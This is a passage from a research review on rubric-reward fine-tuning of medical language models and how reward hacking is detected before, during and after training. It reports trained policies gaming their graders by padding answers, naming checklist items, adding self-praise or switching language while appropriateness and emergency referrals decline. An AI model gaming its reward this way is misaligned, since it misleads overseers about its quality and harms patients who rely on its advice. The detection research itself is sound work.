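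In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on heart questions and tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples. Accuracy was 0.362 before reinforcement fine-tuning, 0.396 with a weighted sum, 0.412 with holistic scoring and 0.502 with their best reward, which adds a bonus for rubrics with many criteria. Their F1 scores follow exactly from these accuracies, so they aren't separate evidence.

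Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the gain to partial credit and stronger rewards for difficult rubrics. But a weighted sum already gives partial credit, and a bonus that multiplied every answer's reward by the same factor would have no effect once GRPO standardises rewards within the group. The benefit must come from some other feature of the reward's shape or from differences between the runs.

A clinician reviewed 56 answers from the best model and found only one incorrect fact. However, five answers missed an emergency referral, and the average rating for awareness of the patient's context was 2.64 out of 5. The clinician labelled one answer unsafe overall but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further medical advice. No one did a matching review of the untrained model, so it isn't known whether training made these failures more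 or less common.

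## How reward hacking is detected before, during and after training

None of the failures described so far lowers the training reward, so developers need a separate measurement to find them. They can make some of these measurements before training, some during it, and others only after it ends. The checks before training require few resources and can prevent a bad run, but they cover only the weaknesses that someone thought to test.

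### Edit tests before training

Before training, developers can test a grader by changing one thing in each of the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for 300 clinical cases, with edits that imitate what trained policies do. Under the ordinary weighted sum, naming one more checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100, while naming only the general topic added nothing. Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbids it. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points.

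Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by 1.1 points, about as much as deleting its key advice. If the effects are additive, deleting the key advice and adding one name would raise an answer's reward by about six points. Some deletions may have lowered the reward only slightly because the original answer had already failed the criterion or gave the advice twice. The small penalty is still a concern because training starts from these same answers.

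The paper also reports results for the same edits under other rewards that were used for training, so we can check how well the test predicts the outcome. The last column shows appropriateness after training, which was 54.1 at the start.

| Training reward | Name an item | Add a needless test | Delete the key advice | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +7.3 | +0.3 | -0.9 | 26.0 |
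| Weighted sum, with an appropriateness criterion | +3.0 | -4.6 | -0.5 | 34.2 |
| Criteria grouped verbatim | -0.3 | -1.4 | -0.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | +1.8 | -2.7 | -1.1 | 36.3 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | +1.4 | -4.5 | -1.2 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | +2.2 | -5.8 | -2.2 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, with an appropriateness criterion | -3.9 | -9.4 | -0.2 | 43.1 |

The test correctly predicts the best and worst rewards but is less reliable for those in between. The reward that adds the most points for naming an item produced the least appropriate answers, and the one that deducts the most produced the most appropriate. Verbatim grouping adds nothing for naming an item, but its answers ended up slightly less appropriate than those from ProRubric, which adds 2.2 points. Across the seven rewards, the needless-test column matches the final ranking slightly better than the naming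 column does (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.68), though seven related rewards are too few to say which edit predicts best. No reward deducts more than 2.2 points for deleting the key advice, even those designed to protect it.

Another edit may explain why all these policies ended below the untrained model. Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item. Under ProRubric, naming an item earns only 6 per cent as much as adding such material, which implies that the material earns more than 30 points, even more than under the weighted sum. The position of the extra material made almost no difference. In 35 matched cases, it added 41.4 points to the weighted sum at the end of the answer and 40.3 inside it, which gives a policy no incentive to keep additions out of the way of urgent advice.

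Outside medicine, the edit tests missed one problem and raised one false alarm. The missed problem was in science, where naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers, but training still lowered appropriateness. In writing, the tests raised a false alarm because adding unrequested material increased the reward by 18.9 points, yet appropriateness rose with training. A large reward increase from additions is a reason to watch a run closely, but it doesn't show that appropriateness will fall.

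Edits can also test a single criterion, such as the appropriateness criterion in the table. The training judge failed 54.0 per cent of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. The failure rate rose to 81.7 per cent when an edit added rubric terms, but only to 57.1 per cent when an edit deleted the key sentence, close to the 56.3 per cent for paraphrasing alone. The criterion is therefore useful for detecting padding but of little use for detecting a missing key sentence.

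This testing takes little compute, since grading 300 answers and six edited versions of each requires 2,100 gradings, about as many as four training steps. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the exploit first. Few people would have thought of translating the answers into Chinese before the policy of Ji and colleagues did it.

Developers can also compare candidate graders with stronger models before training, separately for each kind of judgement. *Eat Your Precision* did this with five candidates and 40 answers. The candidates' judgements correlated with the majority of three frontier models at 0.80 to 0.85 for choosing the better of two answers, but at only 0.35 to 0.58 for deciding whether a sentence was necessary. So a grader that does well on a general test can be poor at the judgement a particular reward relies on.

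### Warning signs during training

The simplest checks during a run are logs of answer length, the number of searches and the language of the answers, which need no judge. In the search-agent experiments of Ji and colleagues, all three changed while the policy exploited its checker. Reward hacking can make answers shorter or longer, since their source checker favoured short answers and most rubric rewards favour long ones.

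Answer length alone can't distinguish reward hacking from improvement. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers got longer under both graders, but the HealthBench score clearly declined only under the weak one. A sharp change in length is still a reason to read some of the answers.

Measurements during training should start early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its 4-billion-parameter models, with three runs per reward, and scored appropriateness on 300 held-out conversations every 50 steps. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300, so more than 60 per cent of the loss came in the first 50 steps. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3. By contrast, the HealthBench score in the weak-grader run of Mahmoud and colleagues kept rising until step 200. The two studies used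 different policies and graders, but a developer who waits for an overall benchmark score to fall could easily miss an early loss in appropriateness.

### The self-internalization gap

Measuring the exploitation rate is expensive because three frontier models must judge the criteria at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a second signal, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the policy's own probabilities. A model meets far more of a rubric when it can read it. The reference judges gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training should teach the policy to write such answers without seeing the rubric, and the gap measures its progress.

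At each checkpoint, the policy writes 10 answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The method then calculates the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once given the question and the rubric ($\ell^{\text{rubric}}$) and once given the question alone ($\ell^{\text{question}}$). For $N$ questions with $K$ answers each, where $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to question $i$, the gap is

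$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\ell^{\text{question}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\Big]$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy generated the answers with access to the rubric and they are less likely without it. If the average log-probability is -0.6 with the rubric and -0.9 without, the gap is -0.3, and a typical token is about 26 per cent less probable without the rubric. If the gap shrinks to -0.2 at a later checkpoint, the policy has moved towards the answers it would generate with the rubric. If the gap widens again while the reward keeps rising, the policy is probably learning something other than the rubric's criteria.

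In four runs, covering medicine and science with a weak and a strong grader, the gap correlated with the reference judges' reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of that reward's peak. In every run, the training reward peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

The peaks are better evidence than the correlations, because any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. In the medical runs with the weak grader, Mahmoud and colleagues report that the gap and the reference reward peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, and 75 steps apart for the 32-billion one. The exact match at 7 billion is partly luck, because the published reference rewards are 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350, a stretch so nearly flat that the peak could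 fall almost anywhere in it. The benefit is also modest. Stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of reference reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where the training reward peaked.

A decline in the answers written with the rubric seems unlikely to explain why the gap closes, because the reference judges scored the medical ones between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout. Longer answers also seem unlikely to explain it, because answers lengthened most in the weak-grader runs, where the gap stopped closing.

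The gap can't detect a bad rubric because its target is an answer written to that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end, although judges working without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model's answers to the final policy's. Measuring the gap also requires the policy's token probabilities, which developers of open models have but customers of commercial services often don't.

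### Planted faults and a detector that reads logs

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need runs in which they know when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (June 2026) to produce such runs, including their experiment with a bonus for self-praise. A second judge checks answers for the planted feature, and the system stores the bonus separately from the rubric score, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to collect it. They date the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature pass set thresholds. They try 12 pairs of thresholds and use the step that comes up most often.

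Eight runs tested four planted features on two datasets, medical data from HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks called VerInstruct. The policy exploited the planted feature in six of the runs.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset from the training logs. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is given the rubrics, the questions, the answers and the total reward at each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down the step at which its frequency began to rise sharply. The table compares the better version of RHDA with a general coding agent, Claude Code running a Sonnet model, and with a fixed monitor that reads three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

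| Data and planted feature | Reference onset | RHDA | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | 68 | missed |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 86 | 93 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 446 | missed |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 132 | 218 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, answer format | 301 | 383 | 437 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 463 | 332 |

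Over all six runs, RHDA's errors add up to 120 steps and the coding agent's to 269. On the three medical runs, RHDA's errors total 18 steps and the coding agent's 16, so RHDA's advantage over this agent comes entirely from the instruction-following data. Other models in the same coding agent did worse on the medical runs, and one placed the onset in the last medical run 302 steps too early. The fixed monitor missed all three medical runs, probably because it judges each step separately, and a kind closing phrase looks suspicious only when nearly every answer has one.

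Policies learned a planted feature sooner when successful answers already tended to contain it. In the first 60 steps on HealthBench, blessing phrases were about as common in successful answers as in others, while self-praise was clearly less common in successful ones. Self-praise did not spread until step 460 but then did the most damage, so a run that shows no sign of reward hacking at step 300 can still develop it later.

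These results are encouraging, but the cases were easy. Each run had one planted fault with a large bonus, and the shortcuts were phrases or formats that a text search can count. A text search would miss a policy that learned to satisfy only half of a two-part criterion. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the comparison could not measure the false alarm rate. The agent also worked on complete logs, including the late answers in which the shortcut is obvious, and would probably do worse when monitoring a run in progress.

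### Which judge to trust after training

After training, developers can score the model's answers with criteria and judges that were not used in training. The choice of judge matters a great deal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored the same medical models with two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-lite, the second of which comes from the same model family as the training grader.

| Policy | Coverage (Doubao-lite) | Coverage (DeepSeek) | Appropriateness (Doubao-lite) | Appropriateness (DeepSeek) |
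|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.1 | 26.6 | 78.0 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 55.8 | 32.1 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 58.6 | 35.1 | 78.7 | 36.3 |

For the weighted sum, Doubao-lite, the judge from the training grader's family, measured three times the gain in coverage that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did and less than a third of the loss in appropriateness. The last row is more worrying, because a developer relying on Doubao-lite could reasonably have released that policy. It improved on both measures when scored by Doubao-lite, but lost 18 points of appropriateness when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Held-out criteria were not enough here, because the judge that applied them seems to miss the same problems as the training grader.

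A judge from another model family avoids that problem, but unrelated judges disagree with each other, especially without a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed two such judges 300 pairs of answers per subject. Each pair had one answer from the untrained model and one from the policy trained with the weighted sum. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it held in both.

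| Subject and judge | Preferred untrained | Preferred trained | Tie or inconsistent | Untrained share of decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 136 | 71 | 93 | 65.7% |
| Medicine, GPT-5.6-luna | 229 | 16 | 55 | 93.6% |
| Science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 262 | 35 | 1.2% |
| Science, GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 15 | 134 | 90.3% |

In medicine, the judges agree in preferring the untrained model but differ on how strongly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in fewer than half of all pairs because it left almost a third undecided. In science, the judges reach opposite conclusions about the same answers.

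In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers overall, but at most 1 per cent of them passed its check for unnecessary or repeated material, compared with 35 to 42 per cent of the untrained model's answers. It seems to have given the extra completeness more weight than the added length, while GPT-5.6-luna did the opposite. A rubric-free comparison leaves that weighting to the judge, so it can catch faults that no criterion covers, but its result partly reflects the judge's preferences.

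The two judges disagree less when they are given the same criteria. On the physicians' criteria in medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna gave very different absolute scores, but both put the loss from weighted-sum training at just over half. They also ranked eleven models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.84). Detailed instructions may also reduce disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues gave three reference judges a long prompt about weighing errors against completeness, and each judge preferred the untrained medical model on 68 to 73 per cent of questions.

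### Scores that penalise length

Some benchmarks now try to detect padding by adjusting scores for length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that evaluations of frontier models have begun to penalise longer answers on HealthBench. It cites two 2026 sources, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and HealthBench Professional, a benchmark based on real clinicians' chats. The adjustment needs no second judge, and it stops a model from raising its score just by writing more.

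Adjusting scores for length can separate two policies whose answers are almost equally appropriate. Suppose a benchmark deducts 0.8 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the untrained model's average length. The policy trained with the weighted sum gained 5.5 points of coverage with 8,700 extra characters, so its adjusted change would be -1.5. The policy trained with the same reward but half the response limit gained 3.8 points with 3,800 extra characters, for an adjusted change of +0.8. The penalty would flag the first policy and pass the second, although their appropriateness scores are 26.0 and 27.1. A length penalty also doesn't account for where in the answer the urgent advice appears.

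Another way to control for length is to have both models answer again under the same token limit. When answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the weighted sum's in 83 per cent of decided pairs. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two policies, though answers can still differ in length below the limit.

### How well judges agree with clinicians

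Most of these checks depend on language models, so it matters how closely the models' verdicts match clinicians'. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with experts' pass-or-fail labels on about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each subject. They report macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores on passes and fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. A coin toss would score at most about 50 out of 100.

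| Judge | Role in the study | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reference | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reference | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Reference | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strong training grader | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Weak training grader | 76.3 | 74.5 |

By this measure, the reference judges agree with the experts no more than the strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, does. When the reference judges reject a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credited, the expert labels give no general reason to think the reference judges are right. GPT-4o-mini is clearly worse, but only by about four points in medicine, which is less than its agreement with the reference judges would suggest. The experts' own inconsistency may keep every judge near 80, or the stronger models may judge in similar ways that differ from the experts'. Several expert labels for each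 verdict would help separate these explanations.

GPT-4.1 had an agreement score of 0.71 on the physicians' consensus criteria, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to the average physician's 0.65. A model can beat the average physician on this measure if it tends to side with the majority. On criteria about emergency referrals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the average physician both scored 0.65. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a physician on emergency referral, the decision that matters most to the man with chest pain, but neither does much better than chance.

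These comparisons validate single verdicts, but they don't show which answer a clinician would rather give to a patient. A direct test would be to show clinicians pairs of answers from before and after training without revealing which is which. Mahmoud and colleagues, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Eat Your Precision* all used language models for that comparison, and the clinician in the study by Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed only the trained model. A study with 100 pairs in which the clinician preferred one answer would be large enough to distinguish DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 66 per cent from GPT-5.6-luna's 94 per cent, because the standard error of the preference rate would be at most 5 percentage points.

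## What is gained and what is lost when the reward rises

Without a blinded comparison by clinicians, the evidence for training medical models against rubrics is mostly benchmark scores, especially from HealthBench. Those scores have risen a lot, but how strongly the rise supports this kind of training depends on how closely each benchmark resembles the training reward and whether anyone also measured the answers in another way.

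### Reported gains on HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues report that their rubric-trained models scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. The rubric-trained models also beat the untrained one. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its leniency would have benefited from it in the test too.

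Rubric training also brought relative gains of up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions used as an independent check. This is good evidence that rubric training can improve a skill that no rubric measures. But the models tested had trained on science rubrics, so we can learn little from this result about models trained on medical rubrics.

When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench conversations, rubric rewards reached 35.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 for a judge given a reference answer and 23.9 for one given neither a rubric nor a reference. They note that testing on the same kind of data amplifies the gains. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly uses 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. It averages results over five training seeds, so chance is less of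 a concern than in most of this literature. However, a random split of one benchmark can only show that the policy didn't memorise particular conversations, because the test rubrics come from the same pool of physicians and reward the same habits as the training rubrics.

The Chinese company Baichuan trained a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), it scored 34.7 on HealthBench-Hard when only GPT-5 had scored higher, at 46.2. The training reward also resembled the test, since it scored answers against weighted rubrics. The model had also gone through extra medical pre-training and supervised training on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics. Baichuan reports better results on medical exam benchmarks as well, but attributes them to an earlier training stage that used answer keys.

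Baichuan-M2 also did well on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses to measure appropriateness. It led the open models and roughly matched the closed ones. A rubric-trained model can therefore score well on these criteria, at least if it is large and its reward includes penalties. Without a score from before the rubric stage, we can't tell whether that stage raised or lowered the result.

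*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as Baichuan-M2 on HealthBench-Hard with an eighth of the parameters. The paper presents this as a sign that rubric rewards can substitute for model size. But HealthBench-Hard measures how well answers satisfy rubrics, which is the skill ORBIT trains, so the smaller model may still know less medicine. Comparing the two models on exam questions would be a better test of their medical knowledge.

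Ahmadi and colleagues trained on one set of rubrics and tested on another, and the clinician's review was their only independent check. Their best model scored 0.502, close to the 0.508 of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, but part of its gain may come from the supervised stage before reinforcement fine-tuning.

A model's HealthBench score can rise substantially while its answers get worse. In *Eat Your Precision*, training with the standard rubric reward raised HealthBench coverage from 13.4 to 25.9 per cent, but GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers on the same benchmark in only 7.1 per cent of comparisons.

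### The over-optimisation curve

Before rubric rewards became common, researchers had already described quality rising and then falling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Measuring real preferences throughout would have required too many human labels, so they treated the score from one "gold-standard" reward model as the true quality.

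They related this quality to the policy's distance from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the trained one, the KL divergence is the average, over answers $y$ that the trained policy writes, of how much more probable it has made them:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality follows

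$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with FORK's). Setting the derivative $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, quality peaks at $d = 2.72$ with a gain of 1.36. The gain drops to 0.98 by $d = 5$ and to zero by $d = 7.39$, though the proxy reward can keep rising throughout. The peak is very sensitive to the constants. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.72 to 4.48, so a modest improvement in the grader could allow much more training before quality declines.

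Later work supports the hump-shaped curve more firmly than the exact formula. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the formula also describes methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

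Some medical runs have the same general shape. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell with a weak grader, but showed no clear decline by step 450 with a strong one. We would expect this if a better grader moves the peak further from the base model. But Mahmoud and colleagues plotted scores against training steps, and a step is not a fixed distance from the base model, so we can't use these runs to confirm the logarithm or estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

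The curve fits appropriateness less well. The formula always predicts a gain at first, because $-\log d$ is large and positive when $d$ is small. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness was already far below its starting value at the first checkpoint, so it either rose and fell within 50 steps or never rose. I would lean towards the second explanation if the two scores were unrelated from the start, but the published checkpoints don't show which is right.

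A more likely reason is that the gold-standard setup had a single measure of quality, which the proxy had learned to imitate, while coverage and appropriateness measure different things.

### KL penalties and early stopping

If quality depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting model, a KL penalty should help by keeping the policy near the point where quality peaks. Baichuan removed the penalty so that it wouldn't constrain reward growth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested several penalty strengths on its 4-billion-parameter medical model, with three training runs for each. The untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness and 26.6 on coverage, with answers of about 3,000 characters.

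| KL coefficient | Weighted sum: appropriateness | Weighted sum: coverage | Weighted sum: length | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 | 36.9 | 30.2 | 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

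With the weighted sum and a weak penalty of 0.01, the policy lost four-fifths of its coverage gain but almost none of its excess length, and appropriateness barely recovered. A penalty of 0.04 restored most of the lost appropriateness but kept only 1.8 of the 5.5 points of added coverage. The paper concludes that the penalty works only by stopping the policy from learning.

That conclusion is fair for the weighted sum but too strong for ProRubric, which groups criteria that must be met together. With a KL penalty of 0.01, ProRubric still gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness. Its coverage gain was about twice that of the weighted sum with a penalty of 0.04, for nearly the same appropriateness. A KL penalty may therefore be more useful with a better reward than for repairing a bad one.

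Early stopping has a similar limitation. Under the weighted sum, most of the loss of appropriateness came in the first 50 steps, so a developer who saved the first checkpoint at step 50 would be too late to avoid it. Stopping there would still be better than continuing. In *Eat Your Precision*, coverage under the standard reward levelled off quickly while precision and the win rate kept falling, which also favours short runs.

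### Supervised training and exam scores

Supervised training can use the same rubrics without making them a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* fine-tuned models on about 26,000 answers released with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six samples under the rubrics. The table compares the results, averaged over three training runs for each trained model.

| Model | Appropriateness | HealthBench | MedQA |
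|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 54.1 | 26.1 | 65.2 |
| 4B, supervised | 66.3 | 35.1 | 59.5 |
| 4B, weighted sum | 26.0 | 31.9 | 62.6 |
| 4B, ProRubric | 36.8 | 34.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, untrained | 62.5 | 31.4 | 69.0 |
| 8B, supervised | 75.6 | 40.4 | 67.8 |
| 8B, weighted sum | 29.5 | 36.4 | 68.9 |
| 8B, ProRubric | 45.8 | 39.9 | 69.9 |

At both sizes, supervised training had the highest appropriateness and the highest HealthBench score. One reason may be that choosing the best of six answers applies only mild optimization pressure. Whatever flaws the rubric has, the distribution of chosen answers can differ from that of the model that wrote them by a KL divergence of at most $\log 6 - 5/6 \approx 0.96$. Reinforcement fine-tuning applies the same rubric hundreds of times to a policy that keeps adapting to it. The quality of the original answers also matters. If a stronger model wrote them,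 part of the gain comes from imitating that model.

Supervised training doesn't always do so well. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model to imitate expert answers, it scored 20.4 per cent on their HealthBench test, compared with 35.9 per cent for a model trained with rubric rewards. They hadn't used rubrics to select the supervised data, which may explain some of the difference.

Supervised training lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's MedQA accuracy by 5.7 points, or about 73 of 1,273 questions. The weighted sum lowered it by 2.6 points, with its three runs ranging from 1.7 to 4.0 points below the untrained model. ProRubric caused almost no loss. At 8 billion parameters, the drop shrank to 1.2 points with supervised training and 0.2 with the weighted sum. The comparison isn't quite even, because one supervised model covered medicine, science, writing and dialogue, while each reinforcement-trained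 policy specialised in one subject. Mixing the subjects could account for some of the supervised model's lost accuracy.

These MedQA results suggest that rubric training mostly preserves the model's ability to choose correct exam answers, especially at the larger size, but not that it teaches much medicine. For comparison, Med-RLVR, which trained directly on exam questions, beat its supervised counterpart by about 8 points on an outside exam.

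*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* infers from the supervised result that the training data lower appropriateness only when they are used as an additive reward. Another of its baselines makes this less certain. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model that can read the rubric acts as a teacher, and the policy learns to match it without receiving a rubric score. Appropriateness still fell to 41.7 and coverage to 25.6, and MedQA accuracy dropped by 4.4 points. This method had a much smaller limit on answer length, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an additive reward can't have caused its losses.

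### Weighing coverage against precision

FORK, the reward that also scores whether each sentence is necessary and correct, uses a parameter $\beta$ to set the trade-off between recall and precision. Recall gets $\beta^2$ times the weight of precision, so a value of 1.25 makes recall count about 1.56 times as much. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores on RubricHub's medical test questions. The F1 column averages the F1 scores of individual answers, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

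| Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 26.3 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| Preference only | 27.5 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1.25$ | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| FORK, $\beta = 2$ | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

The standard reward left F1 almost unchanged because the loss of precision offset the gain in recall. Raising FORK's recall weight from 1 to 1.25 brought recall up to the standard reward's level but lowered precision by 4.2 points. Raising the weight to 2 lowered precision further without improving recall, so there is little reason to go that high.

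Whether 1.25 is better than 1 depends on the questions. With the second set of judging instructions, using 1.25 instead of 1 raised the win rate against the base model from 84.8 to 89.3 per cent on RubricHub questions but lowered it from 88.6 to 84.6 per cent on HealthBench. These differences are small enough that other training runs might reverse them.

The preference-only reward drops the separate scores. A judge compares each answer with the base model's, taking coverage, necessity and correctness into account, and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The trained policy beat the base model in 65.4 per cent of comparisons, nearly as often as FORK's did, but its recall was only 27.5. Recall was probably low because answers that all beat the base model's get the same reward, so adding useful content no longer raises it. The test is also closer to this reward than to the others,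 since both use a judge to compare an answer with the base model's.

Baichuan added a bonus for brevity after finding that its model's answers tended to "cover everything". The bonus for an answer of $L$ tokens is $4/\sqrt{L}$, which gives 0.126 for 1,000 tokens and 0.089 for 2,000. It applies only when the group's rubric scores pass a threshold and the answer scores well enough. The cut-off is the 80th percentile in the paper's text but the 20th in its formula, so it's unclear how many answers qualify. Baichuan reports that answers became shorter while the score on a sample of HealthBench kept rising. An answer that omits something important could still earn the bonus if the judge scores it leniently.

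Better grading also costs more. Mahmoud and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini, and give this as one reason weak graders remain common. FORK needs more grading work per answer than the standard reward, and each training run in *Eat Your Precision* involved about 600,000 answers. Baichuan reduced the computation needed for grading by sending criteria for the same conversation to the same server, which could then reuse its processing of the shared text.

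### Is the untrained model a fair standard?

Most of the losses in these studies are measured against the untrained model, which is an imperfect standard because its answers are cautious and omit most of what the rubrics ask for. A short answer that hedges and recommends seeing a doctor can satisfy many of the consensus criteria while telling the patient little. The fall from 54.1 to 26.0 may therefore partly reflect a different balance between caution and completeness, which some patients or clinicians might prefer.

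The test format may strengthen or weaken this argument. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grades a single reply, so the model cannot supply later what it left out. In a real conversation, a brief reply that asks the right question could lead to better advice than several pages written without the answer. In such cases, coverage overstates the benefit of saying everything at once. But a patient with an emergency may not write again, and for that person an omission in the first reply is a real failure.

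The other reading is that training makes answers worse in ways that greater completeness doesn't require. The supervised models support this reading because they improved on both appropriateness and HealthBench over the untrained ones, which couldn't happen if more complete answers had to be less appropriate. FORK also supports it, with higher coverage than the base model and higher ratings for both completeness and safety. In the strong-grader run of Mahmoud and colleagues, ratings for factual correctness also fell, and a preference for fuller answers can't justify additional false claims.

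The evidence suggests that the weighted sum did real harm, although part of the fall is probably a change of balance. It is less clear whether ProRubric did harm, because the two judges that compared its answers with the untrained model's without using a rubric reached opposite conclusions.

Researchers could distinguish between the readings inexpensively by instructing the untrained model to answer more thoroughly until its coverage matched the trained policy's 32.1, then comparing appropriateness. If the instructed model also dropped to about 26, the loss would be a consequence of greater coverage in a model of that size. If it stayed near 50, training would have caused most of the damage. It would also help to break down the lost points, since failures to give a clear emergency referral would count as harm, while failures on verbosity alone could reflect a different balance. Clinicians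 reviewing both sets of answers could record dangerous omissions and dangerous statements separately, since a cautious model would tend to leave out important information, while a model that gives overfull answers would tend to include dangerous statements.
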